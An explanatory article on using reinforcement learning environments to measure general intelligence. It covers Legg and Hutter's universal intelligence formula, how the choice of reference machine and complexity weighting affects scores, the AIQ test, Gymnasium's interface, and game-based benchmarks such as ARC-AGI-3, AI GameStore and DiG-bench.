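# Reinforcement learning environments as tests of general intelligence

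## How a test is built from an agent, an environment and a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. A system takes an action, observes what follows, receives a number that rates how well things are going, and acts again. Researchers developed the method to train programs that play games or control robots, but it also works as a test. An examiner can put a system into an unfamiliar situation, let it act for a while and add up the numbers. The total across many different situations is a candidate measure of general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of problem instead of skill at one.

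Most intelligence tests for people, such as IQ tests, set one-off questions and mark the answers, so they measure the ability to learn only indirectly, through what a person already knows and can do. The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) contrasted these "static" tests with "dynamic" ones in *Universal Intelligence*, the paper that most later work on formal tests cites. In a dynamic test, an examiner sets a series of problems, responds to each attempt and sees how quickly the person improves. Dynamic tests of people are expensive and leave room for the examiner's bias, but when the subject is a machine, a program can take over the examiner's job.

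Legg and Hutter also condensed a collection of psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The rest of their theory precisely defines the agent, the goals and the environments.

### The exchange, step by step

The agent is the system under test. The environment is everything the agent interacts with during the test. The two take turns, and the environment goes first. It sends an observation, o₁, and a reward, r₁. The agent replies with an action, a₁. The environment answers with a new observation and reward, o₂ and r₂, the agent chooses a₂, and so on. The record of everything exchanged so far is the history:

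o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

The agent chooses its actions from a fixed finite list, such as left, right, up and down. Rewards are numbers between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's illustrations, the environment can send "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1.0 or "hot" with 0.3. An agent that received enough of these signals could work out that it should aim for warm.

Formally, the agent is a rule, π, that turns the history into the next action. The rule may involve chance, so π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent picks a₂ after the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂. The environment is a rule of the same kind, μ, that turns the history into the next observation and reward. Neither definition depends on how the rule works internally, so the agent can be a lookup table, a neural network or a person pressing buttons. This makes the framework attractive for comparing very different systems.

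The test includes a reward so that the agent can find out what it should be doing. People can explain a goal to each other in words, but the designer of a general test, like an animal trainer, cannot assume that the subject understands language. Legg and Hutter therefore made collecting reward the agent's goal in every environment and let the environment determine what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

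An agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents is better can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. Their totals are equal after 640 rounds, and after 1,000 the explorer has 936 and the quick agent 900.

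The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward i rounds away by γⁱ. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 when it lies ten rounds ahead and for about 0.004 when it lies a hundred ahead, so an agent gains little by planning further than about 20 rounds. Legg and Hutter did not want a measure of intelligence to depend on anyone's choice of γ. They admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which makes the value a plain expected sum:

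V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Their overall measure, universal intelligence, adds up these values over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with a small gambling game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The observation is the number of heads, which the agent sees whether it wins or loses.

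With fair coins the rule μ is short. Whatever the history, no heads comes up with probability 1/4, one head with 1/2 and two heads with 1/4, and the reward is 1 exactly when the guess matches. (Legg and Hutter's own formula lumps the losing results together, so its figure of 3/4 after a guess of 0 or 2 is the chance of losing at all and not the chance of any single result.) The best agent is equally short: always guess one head. It wins half the rounds. An agent that guesses at random wins

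1/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/3

of them. Random guessing in fact wins a third of the rounds with any pair of coins, because the probabilities of the three results always add up to 1.

If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, of one head 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and of none 0.01. The agent that always guesses one, which was unbeatable with fair coins, now does worse than random guessing, while an agent that always guesses two wins 81% of rounds. Guessing two is better than guessing one whenever the chance of heads, p, is above 2/3, because p² is then greater than 2p(1 − p).

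An agent that knows nothing about the coins in advance can still do well if it keeps count. Suppose it guesses one head for the first 20 rounds, notices that about nine tosses in ten are heads, and guesses two from then on. Over 100 rounds it can expect about 68 dollars (20 × 0.18 + 80 × 0.81). The agent that always guesses one head can expect 18, and an agent that knew the bias from the start could expect 81. The learning agent therefore expects to earn 13 dollars less than it would if it had known the bias, a loss that can be measured by a test that runs over time but not by a single question.

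### How much of the past the environment depends on

In the Two Coins Game, the past helps the agent but doesn't affect the coins. In other environments it affects both, and the theory classifies these environments by how much of the history determines what happens next.

The standard textbook case is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a process in which the environment is always in some state, the agent sees that state, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the agent's action. In one of their examples, a robot collects empty cans, and its battery is either high or low. If it searches for cans on a low battery, the battery may run out, and the robot loses 3 points if it needs rescuing. The odds of this don't depend on how the battery came to be low. Sutton and Barto therefore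 require the description of the state to include everything about the past that matters for the future. The Two Coins Game is a very small case, since nothing carries over from one round to the next. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, call such single-step processes "contextual bandits".

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the environment still moves from state to state by the same kind of rule, but the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. The coin game becomes a POMDP if the environment picks a bias at random before the first round and hides it from the agent. The bias is then a hidden state, and the tosses are clues to it. The agent's best guess depends on every toss so far, although earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Gazi and colleagues point out that data from such an environment will appear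 to depend on the whole history even when the underlying process does not.

Legg and Hutter's μ is more general still, because it can depend on the entire history. In another variant with fair coins, every even-numbered round repeats the result of the round with half its number, so round 10 copies round 5 and round 200 copies round 100. The environment has to store half the game, so no fixed number of states is enough. An agent that keeps the full record and notices the pattern wins every even round and half the odd ones, or three quarters in all. An agent that looks only at the latest toss wins only about half. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses the name "general reinforcement learning" for this setting, where no summary simpler than the history is sufficient in general. This setting includes the narrower classes. For example, Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions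 of General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that every POMDP with finitely many states is also a history-based process.

Gazi and colleagues grant that every environment becomes Markov if the whole history counts as the state, which might seem to make the distinction empty, but they warn that such a state may be impractically large. It also never occurs twice in the same run, because the history grows at every step, so an agent that learns what to do in each state separately can never reuse what it learned earlier in the run. If an environment displays its full state, including any time remaining, an agent that already knows the rules can play as well as possible without memory. An agent that has to learn the rules still needs memory, just as the agent facing coins of unknown bias needs its count of heads. To test whether an agent also keeps track of things it can no longer observe, the tester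 needs environments that hide part of their state.

### The same loop as software

In 2016 the company OpenAI turned this loop into a widely used piece of software, *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016). It is a collection of environments, from Atari games to simulated robots, that all use the same two commands. "Reset" starts a new episode, which is one run of interaction from a starting state to an end or a cut-off, and returns the first observation. "Step" passes an action to the environment and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag that marks whether the episode is over. The software contains no agent because Brockman and colleagues wanted users to be free to build agents in any style, including ones that learn after every step and ones that learn later from a batch of records.

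Gym's maintained successor is Gymnasium, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, present. A run of the Two Coins Game under its conventions would look like this:

```python
heads, info = env.reset()
history, winnings = [heads], 0
while True:
    guess = agent(history)
    heads, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(guess)
    history += [guess, heads, reward]
    winnings += reward
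    if terminated or truncated:
        break
```

The function `agent` is π, and `env` is μ. The code departs slightly from the formal definition. "Reset" returns no reward, so r₁ is missing, and the first observation is only a placeholder because no coins have fallen yet. Towers and colleagues map the calls onto a POMDP. "Reset" draws a starting state and returns what the agent can see of it, and "step" moves to a new state and returns the reward and an observation of that state.

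In CartPole, a typical environment built into Gymnasium, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. According to *Basic Usage*, a guide from Gymnasium's maintainer, the Farama Foundation, each observation consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The agent's two actions push the cart left or right, and it earns 1 point for every step the pole stays upright.

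Version 0.26 of Gym replaced a single flag called "done" with the two flags at the end of the loop, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. "Terminated" means that the episode reached a natural end, such as the fall of the pole. "Truncated" means that time ran out. Towers and colleagues explain the difference with a car race, in which the same track and rewards call for different behaviour depending on what the end of an episode means. If the race ends after the last lap, the best driver crosses the line at full speed even if a crash would follow, because nothing after the line counts. If the clock merely stops the recording there, the agent should drive as though the race went on, which is safer and a little slower.

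### Four choices behind every test

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier and shorter version of their theory, held that fully defining the environment is enough to test an agent in any given way. This is right in the formalism, since μ can include the goal, the clock and the end of the game. In practice, a test designer makes four separate decisions, and the coin game shows that each can change which agent does better.

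Building a test includes choosing its set of environments, and this choice affects how well an agent scores. In one simple game, an agent guesses how many heads will come up in two tosses of a coin. If every coin is fair, always guessing one head is the best strategy. If the coins' chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same strategy wins only a third of its rounds on average, no more than random guessing. An agent that knew each coin's bias would win about 63%.

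The interface is the form in which observations, actions and rewards reach the agent. The number of heads could arrive as a digit, a photograph or a sentence, and an agent may cope with one of these and fail at another. The interface can also leave out information. If the agent sees its winnings but never the coins, and wins 18% of the time by always guessing one head, it can't tell whether the coins land heads 90% or 10% of the time. It has to try a different guess to find out.

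The test also needs a protocol, which sets how long an episode lasts, how much time the agent has, and whether it may practise. With the evenly spread biases and only one round per pair of coins, no strategy can score above a third, because each of the three results is equally likely before the first toss. A test that short can't distinguish agents that learn from agents that don't. Given a thousand rounds with each pair, an agent that counts heads gets close to 63%, while the agents that do not learn stay at a third.

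The score is calculated from the record and depends on which rounds are counted. The agent that learned the 90% bias in 20 rounds finishes 13 dollars behind the agent that knew it from the start, but the two are equal over the last ten rounds. Brockman and colleagues made this distinction between final performance and the time needed to reach it. They asked users to consider both, because anyone with enough computing power can raise final performance without a better algorithm.

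### A current test: ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which these four choices are unusual. The foundation, started by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, runs a series of puzzle benchmarks that began in 2019. In the earlier ones, the test-taker had to work out the rule behind a few pairs of static pictures. This one consists of 135 small video games, with 25 public and 110 kept back for testing. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture would help as little as possible.

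Each observation is a frame, a 64 × 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Software agents receive the colours as whole numbers from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*. A turn can return several frames in a row when something moves across the screen. The agent then picks one action. The options are up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and each game permits only some of these. ARC Prize's *Actions* links four of the keys to up, down, left and right, while the fifth might rotate an object in one game and pick it up in another. The reply to each action lists which controls are available next but, as ARC Prize notes, not which of the 4,096 cells respond to a click.

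The games come with no instructions or stated goal. In the official runs, language models are told only that they are playing a game and should win. Each game is a series of levels, at least six under the design rules, and a level ends when the player meets a win condition that the player has to discover. The first level is deliberately easy and serves as a wordless tutorial. In a sample game from the ARC Prize documentation, coloured blocks lie scattered over the grid, a click removes a block, and the level ends when none remain. A person would have to click to learn any of this, but would probably need only a few clicks.

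The software uses the same "reset" and "step" commands as Gym, but its "step" doesn't return a separate reward. It returns only the frames, the number of levels completed and whether the game is won, lost or still going. A programmer could create a reward by giving the agent a point whenever the level count rises, but it would be zero on nearly every turn. The agent must therefore guess from the frames what is worth trying, whereas Legg and Hutter's agent has a running reward signal to follow.

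The games are also partially observed. When the ARC Prize Foundation checks a game by mapping its possible positions, its software identifies each position by the frame and additional hidden information. An agent that reacts only to the latest frame can therefore miss something that matters. The software around a language model may store earlier frames and notes, so it also affects the result. In one environment, the same model scored 0.0% without such software and 97.1% with it.

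A game changes only when the agent acts, so quick reflexes bring no advantage. A run stops when the agent has used five times as many actions on a level as the median human player, which is a truncation in Gymnasium's terms. The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing the game for the first time. Only moves sent to the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length or call other programs between moves without adding to its total.

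## Choosing the environments and how much each one counts

A team of designers made the ARC-AGI-3 games by hand. Legg and Hutter wanted a set of environments that depended as little as possible on anyone's taste or culture, so they started with every environment their definition allows and removed only those they could not use.

The full set of environments is far too large. There are more ways to assign probabilities to observations and rewards than there are finite descriptions, so most environments have no finite description. No computer could run them, and they would contain little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter kept only the computable environments, whose probabilities a program can calculate. There are still infinitely many of these, with no upper limit on their complexity, and they can involve chance. The Two Coins Game belongs to the set because a short program can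 state the probabilities of the tosses, even though no program can predict the tosses themselves. Legg and Hutter knew of no evidence that the physical universe lies outside the set.

An infinite list of environments has no ordinary average, so some environments have to count for more than others. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) makes the same point by noting that no uniform probability distribution exists on the integers.

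### Why simpler environments count for more

Legg and Hutter arrived at their weights by asking what an agent should believe when several explanations fit everything it has seen. They give the example of having to say what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, as in an IQ test. Most people answer 10, because the rule seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Test markers accept 10 as correct because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

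An agent can follow this principle and still do badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By the 13th note a sensible player is saying "Yes" every time, but at the 13th "Yes" the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. A worse reasoner can therefore do better in a single environment, so Legg and Hutter wanted weights under which good reasoning earns more reward on average.

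They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself. To apply K to environments, Legg and Hutter numbered the computable environments and took the complexity of each one's number. Each additional bit halves the weight, which gives universal intelligence its formula:

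Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can never exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the value that agent π achieves in μ. An environment with a complexity of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, and one with 15 bits has 1/32,768. No program for the reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1 and the score lies between 0 and 1.

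Legg and Hutter checked the formula against a series of simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and chess is complex enough to carry little weight. It ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after each observation and picks the best one nine times out of ten. This learner fails in an environment that rewards any action different from the one before, because its table doesn't record its own past actions. An agent that also records its past actions ranks higher.

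Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every round. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next round gives 16 times the reward for resting in that round. An agent that climbs at every opportunity collects more than five times as much reward as one that always rests, but an agent that looks only at the next reward will stay at the bottom. An agent that considers the next two rewards will climb, so it again ranks higher.

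AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, gives each a prior probability of 2^(−K), and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter didn't know how high people would score, but thought it might not be very high because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

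### Complexity is not difficulty

The formula gives more weight to simpler environments, which are not necessarily easier. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with many complex relationships between actions and observations, in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. A program for this environment has to be long, so its complexity is high, but an agent that does nothing performs as well as any other. On this view, an environment's difficulty depends on the complexity of its simplest good strategy. Legg and Hutter nevertheless weighted by the complexity of the environment, because Occam's razor applies to models of the world, not to strategies.

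An environment can also be complex in a part that the agent never reaches. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) describe an environment that is trivial unless the agent starts with a particular sequence of n actions, which leads to a complicated region. With two possible actions and n = 20, an agent acting at random has about one chance in a million of reaching that region. In another example, the environment shows no pattern for 1,000 rounds and then repeats those rounds forever. Its program is long because it has to contain all 1,000 rounds, but an agent with a large memory only has to wait for them to repeat and then copy what it stored. They conclude that a difficult environment must have a high K, that many environments with a high K are not difficult, and that an environment with a low K will always look simple.

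The last of these claims is safe only for the very shortest programs. Schaul and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit into a few lines. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention in a footnote that a simple program can print the digits of π, which look random. An environment that rewarded an agent for guessing the next digit would have a low K, but most learners would fail in it.

But those programs may dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less, in which very little can happen, carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for the infinitely many others. They also object that the formula would give a low score to a genius who was not very adept at simple things. Schaul and colleagues disagree, because they doubt the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who cannot tie his shoes. They also argue that complex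 environments are so numerous that their combined weight is substantial. That weight depends on how the reference machine encodes its programs, so it has to be worked out for each machine.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed leaving out every environment below some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to set the minimum, that a test without simple environments can't measure weak agents, and that complex environments need long interactions before their results are reliable.

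### The choice of reference machine can decide the ranking

Any universal computer can imitate any other if it has a translation program. Switching from one reference machine to another therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator, to the complexity of any object. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for an object with a complexity of a million bits, but they matter a great deal for the short programs that carry most of the weight in Υ, because 10 bits change a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

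This makes it easy to build a reference machine that favors a chosen agent. Suppose the agent always presses "left". On the new machine, the one-bit program "0" stands for an environment that gives rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on as long as the agent presses "left". If the agent presses anything else, the rewards stop permanently. All other programs are ordinary ones with ten 1s in front. The machine can still run everything, and no environment's complexity rises by more than ten bits. But the agent that always presses "left" now scores at least 0.5. An agent that starts with "right" gets nothing from the special environment and at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, from all the others together. An agent that explores will eventually press another key in the special environment and lose the remaining reward.

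Hibbard argued in 2009 that the measure is biased without restrictions on the choice of machine. Marcus Hutter, one of the measure's two inventors, and Jan Leike proved a stronger result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any computable agent, there is a universal machine on which it scores close to the maximum, and an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that universal intelligence is entirely subjective.

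Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggested allowing only simple machines, which would exclude one with a special rule for pressing "left", and they expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But they knew of no satisfactory way to identify the simplest machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that natural machines also weight environments differently. A machine that resembles the programming language Lisp gives more weight to environments that can be described compactly using lists, while one that resembles the language Prolog gives more weight to environments with logical rules. A designer who wants results that carry over to the real world could build three-dimensional space and elementary physics into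 the machine, but it would then be harder to develop and no longer simple.

### Environments in which the agent's choices matter

Some environments can't distinguish between agents, whichever reference machine is used. For example, an environment that always sends the same observation and reward gives every agent the same score, but it gets a large weight on many reference machines because its program is very short. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe exclude such environments by admitting only reward-sensitive ones, in which the agent can still affect its reward at any point.

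In their definition, a deterministic environment is n-actions reward-sensitive if, after every possible sequence of actions a₁…a_k, there are two continuations of the same length m, with m no greater than n, that lead to different total rewards:

R(a₁…a_k b₁…b_m) ≠ R(a₁…a_k c₁…c_m)

Here R is the sum of the rewards that a sequence of actions earns. For environments that involve chance, the definition would compare expected sums instead.

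The condition allows some actions not to matter and some mistakes to be permanent. For example, an agent may walk through a wrong door and be unable to return, as long as its behaviour behind the door still affects its reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered and rejected a stricter requirement, ergodicity, under which the agent can get from any state to every possible observation. They argued that many real situations offer no second chance, and that an agent that always has one can be greedy and thoughtless without lasting harm.

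A small n guarantees that the agent never goes long without a chance to affect its reward. With n = 1, the agent always has at least two actions that lead to different rewards in the next step.

Reward sensitivity rules out some familiar games. In draughts, a player can reach a position in which every move loses against good play. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest awarding points for holding out longer, so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25. The game with the banknotes and the gun also fails the condition, because nothing the player does after the shot makes any difference. A test that follows the rule strictly can't include fatal mistakes, although avoiding them is a large part of acting sensibly in the real world. The rule also allows some useless environments, such as those where the reward depends on the agent's actions through a formula too irregular to learn. Every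 action in them matters, but no agent does better than chance.

### A measure of complexity that a computer can calculate

No program can calculate K for every object. To show that a program is the shortest that produces a given result, someone would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those run on without any sign of whether they will ever stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with a quantity called Kt-max, which also counts running time:

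Kt-max(μ, n) = min over p of [ length of p + log(longest response time of p) ]

The minimum is over all programs p that produce the environment μ. The response time is the largest number of computing steps that p needs to answer an action in the first n rounds. If the logarithm is to base 2, a 20-bit program that may take 1,024 steps to respond has a total of 20 + 10 = 30, while a 25-bit program that never takes more than 8 steps has a total of 25 + 3 = 28 and so counts as simpler. Doubling the longest response time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program, so environments that take hours to respond become very unlikely. The limit of n rounds is necessary because some environments slow down without end. For example, an environment that checks whether the current round number is prime needs more steps as the numbers grow, so its Kt-max would be infinite without a limit.

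Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then define a finite test. The examiner draws a set of m reward-sensitive environments, each with a probability that depends on 2^(−Kt-max). The agent acts for n rounds in each environment, and the examiner averages the results. Later versions also require balanced environments, in which random behaviour earns zero on average, and adjust the environments' complexity to the agent during the test.

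This test weights environments differently from Legg and Hutter's. Simplicity affects which environments are included, but each is included only once and all count equally in the average. With 100 environments, the simplest one counts for 1% of the score rather than half. This largely answers the objection that a handful of trivial environments determine the score.

Calculating Kt-max can still be impractical. Legg and Veness report a similar problem with the C-test, an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo in which people continue series of letters. Working out the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

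### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness avoided this cost with a method that never calculates complexity at all. They generate random bits until these form a complete program, and use the program as an environment. The probability of generating a particular program of l bits is 2^(−l), so short programs turn up more often and the sampling takes care of the weights. An agent's score, its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, is its average total reward over N sampled programs:

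AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ)

This differs slightly from Υ because every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, whereas in Υ the weight depends only on the shortest one.

The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight instructions for moving along a tape of cells, raising or lowering the number in a cell, reading, writing and repeating. In each round, the environment program's input tape holds the agent's recent actions. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next is the observation. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that produces a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. They also used one random bit per program to decide whether to reverse the sign of every reward, which gives an agent acting at random an expected score of zero.

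Some random programs are unusable as environments. Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round, which about 10% did. They also removed pointless code, such as a plus followed immediately by a minus, and discarded programs that lacked either a reading or a writing instruction. This last rule partly enforces reward sensitivity, because a program that never reads the agent's actions can't respond to them. However, a program that does read them may still set the reward without using them.

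They tested six kinds of agent, which came out in this order after 100,000 rounds per environment, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Acts at random |
| Freq | Prefers the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns a value for each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also passes credit back to earlier actions |
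| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as an approximation of AIXI |

The Random agent scored zero, as intended, and the others ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected. Each agent was tested on 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation. All the learning agents scored lower with fewer rounds per environment, but only MC-AIXI changed rank, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. MC-AIXI also scored higher when it simulated more futures, as it should if the measure is sensible.

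The order stayed the same when Legg and Veness varied the machine's number of symbols from 2 to 20, lengthened the observations, and swapped the reward and the observation on the output tape. But these are all variants of one machine, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). The results for the simpler learners matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Contrary to the original report, the number of available actions also affected the results somewhat. Vadinský judged the test reliable on the whole but sensitive to its settings.

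Legg and Veness also measured how their machine spread the weight. In a sample of 200,000 usable programs, almost 40% were at most 10 symbols long, and a significant share had 20 symbols or more. So for this machine, Schaul and colleagues were right that the complex environments together carry substantial weight. The filters contributed to this by removing the very shortest programs, which have no room for both a reading and a writing instruction. Legg and Veness looked through the environments and found those with fewer than 5 symbols uninteresting and many of those with 30 incomprehensible.

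Environments of this kind may suit machines better than people. Legg and Veness cite a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning in small, randomly generated environments. They suspected that the simple random patterns favoured the algorithm. A person's low score on such a test would be weak evidence of how they cope with ordinary life, which is a reason to look for environments elsewhere.

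### Games made for people

Schaul and colleagues proposed restricting the environments to games. A game usually comes with a score, which can serve as the reward, and most games let a weak player make some progress while leaving room for a strong one to do better. Between them, games also call on almost every human mental skill. A program would generate games at random in a game description language, a notation for writing down rules. The complexity of a game would be the length of its description plus the logarithm of its computing time. If the game includes an opponent, the opponent's program would count too, so chess against Deep Blue would be more complex than chess against a beginner and would carry less weight.

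The weights now depend on the choice of description language, as they did on the choice of reference machine. Noughts and crosses takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition and six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games. When every additional bit halves the weight, the same game can count for almost nothing in the first language and a lot in the second. Schaul and colleagues accept that every existing language is biased towards certain kinds of game, and suggest running separate competitions with different languages.

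They also consider the objection that most random games would be meaningless. They answer that every agent will fail the impossible games and every reasonable agent will solve the trivial ones, so the interesting games will determine how the agents rank. But the examiner still has to run all the useless games, so they suggest checking games automatically for playability first.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) weighted games by human taste instead of by how short their descriptions are. Their ideal set, the "Multiverse of Human Games", contains every game that people could design and other people could enjoy, with more weight for games that people are more likely to create and spread. Ying and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, argue partly against universal distributions like Legg and Hutter's, which give most of their weight to games that nobody would build or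 want to play. They argue that people invent games as practice for real-life challenges, so the games that spread are a condensed collection of the skills that life demands. If this is right, the set is well suited to measuring human-like intelligence. Using it means giving up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure that is independent of any species.

The team started with the top 100 iPhone and iPad games in each of five categories in 15 countries, 7,500 in all, and added 500 independent games from the PC platform Steam. They kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then narrowed these to 100 that it judged suitable as tests, meaning games that take only a few minutes, have a measurable score, can run in a web browser and, unlike poker, need no special knowledge.

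The team could not use the original games, partly because of copyright, so another language model wrote a simplified version of each from a description. A member of the team then played it and asked for corrections, 4.7 times on average. Producing a finished game took about half an hour. To check the copies, people compared clips of them with clips of the originals and rated the similarity of the game mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for clips of unrelated games.

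Ying and colleagues tested 106 people and seven models from 2025. Each person played ten of the games for two minutes each. The software paused the game every second so the models could choose their next moves. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. On 30–40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they reached 10–30%, and on a few easy ones they beat the median player. They did worst on games that require memory, planning or figuring out how an unfamiliar world works.

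The 8.5% figure depends heavily on how the game scores are combined. Ying and colleagues used the geometric mean, which penalizes failures more than an ordinary average does, and counted any score below 1% as 1%. Suppose a model scores 20% of the human median on 65 games and zero on the other 35. Its ordinary average is 13% and its geometric mean is 7%. With a minimum of 0.1% instead of 1%, the same results would give a geometric mean of about 3%.

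The sample is also much narrower than the ideal. Action and casual games are the most common types, every game uses only the keyboard, and the selection excluded games that take long to learn or play. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their first hundred games cover only a limited range, and they plan to add games that are longer or require more social reasoning.

### Games built for the test

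Another drawback of popular games is that language models' training data may include text about them. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio to invent new games for ARC-AGI-3. Its designers had to avoid similarities with existing games and combine several mechanics in each new one. Every game also had to pass a series of checks.

One group of checks screens out levels that can be won by luck. A program presses buttons at random for up to 50,000 steps and then for a million, and it must not complete any level after the first. Other software maps the game as a network of positions. It begins at the starting position, tries every permitted action, records the position that follows, and merges identical positions. It then calculates the probability that random play completes the level, or bounds on that probability if the network is too large to explore fully. The foundation accepts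 a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. It allows a higher rate for tutorial levels, and random play wins the tutorial level of one public game once in 355 tries.

This rule is a more direct way than reward sensitivity to deal with environments that reward every agent equally, because it measures what an agent without any understanding would achieve. However, it is worse at telling weak agents apart. Legg and Veness's test could separate a random agent from one that only tracks which action earns the most reward, whereas both would score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3.

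The designers also check for games that are too similar. They ask whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably not distinct enough. The idea resembles Kolmogorov complexity, since two games that share their logic should also share most of their solution. The 50% threshold is lenient, though, so the check catches near-copies but lets through games that overlap a good deal. If each game needs a 100-line program, the pair fails only if a single program of 100 lines or fewer solves both, meaning the second game adds nothing. If the shortest solutions are 150 and 50 lines, the pair can't fail, because any program that solves both must have at least 150 lines and the limit is again 100.

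Ten members of the public try each game before it is included, and the foundation returns it to its designer unless at least two of them complete every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game passed this test, not that a typical person solves them all.

The non-public games form two sets of 55, one for testing commercial models over the internet and one for the official competition. They are deliberately harder than the public games and use largely different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less. All games count equally in the final score, but within a game each level is weighted by its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The foundation's reason is that a player can sometimes pass an early level by luck, while later levels require an understanding of the whole game. Legg and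 Hutter's formula instead gives the most weight to the simplest environments.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is a comparable set of 70 text-based games. Each observation is a short string of characters, and the player must discover the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them. Each game was won by at least one person at the first attempt. Among the models tested on the full set, Claude Opus 5 won the most games, 50, and the weakest model won one.

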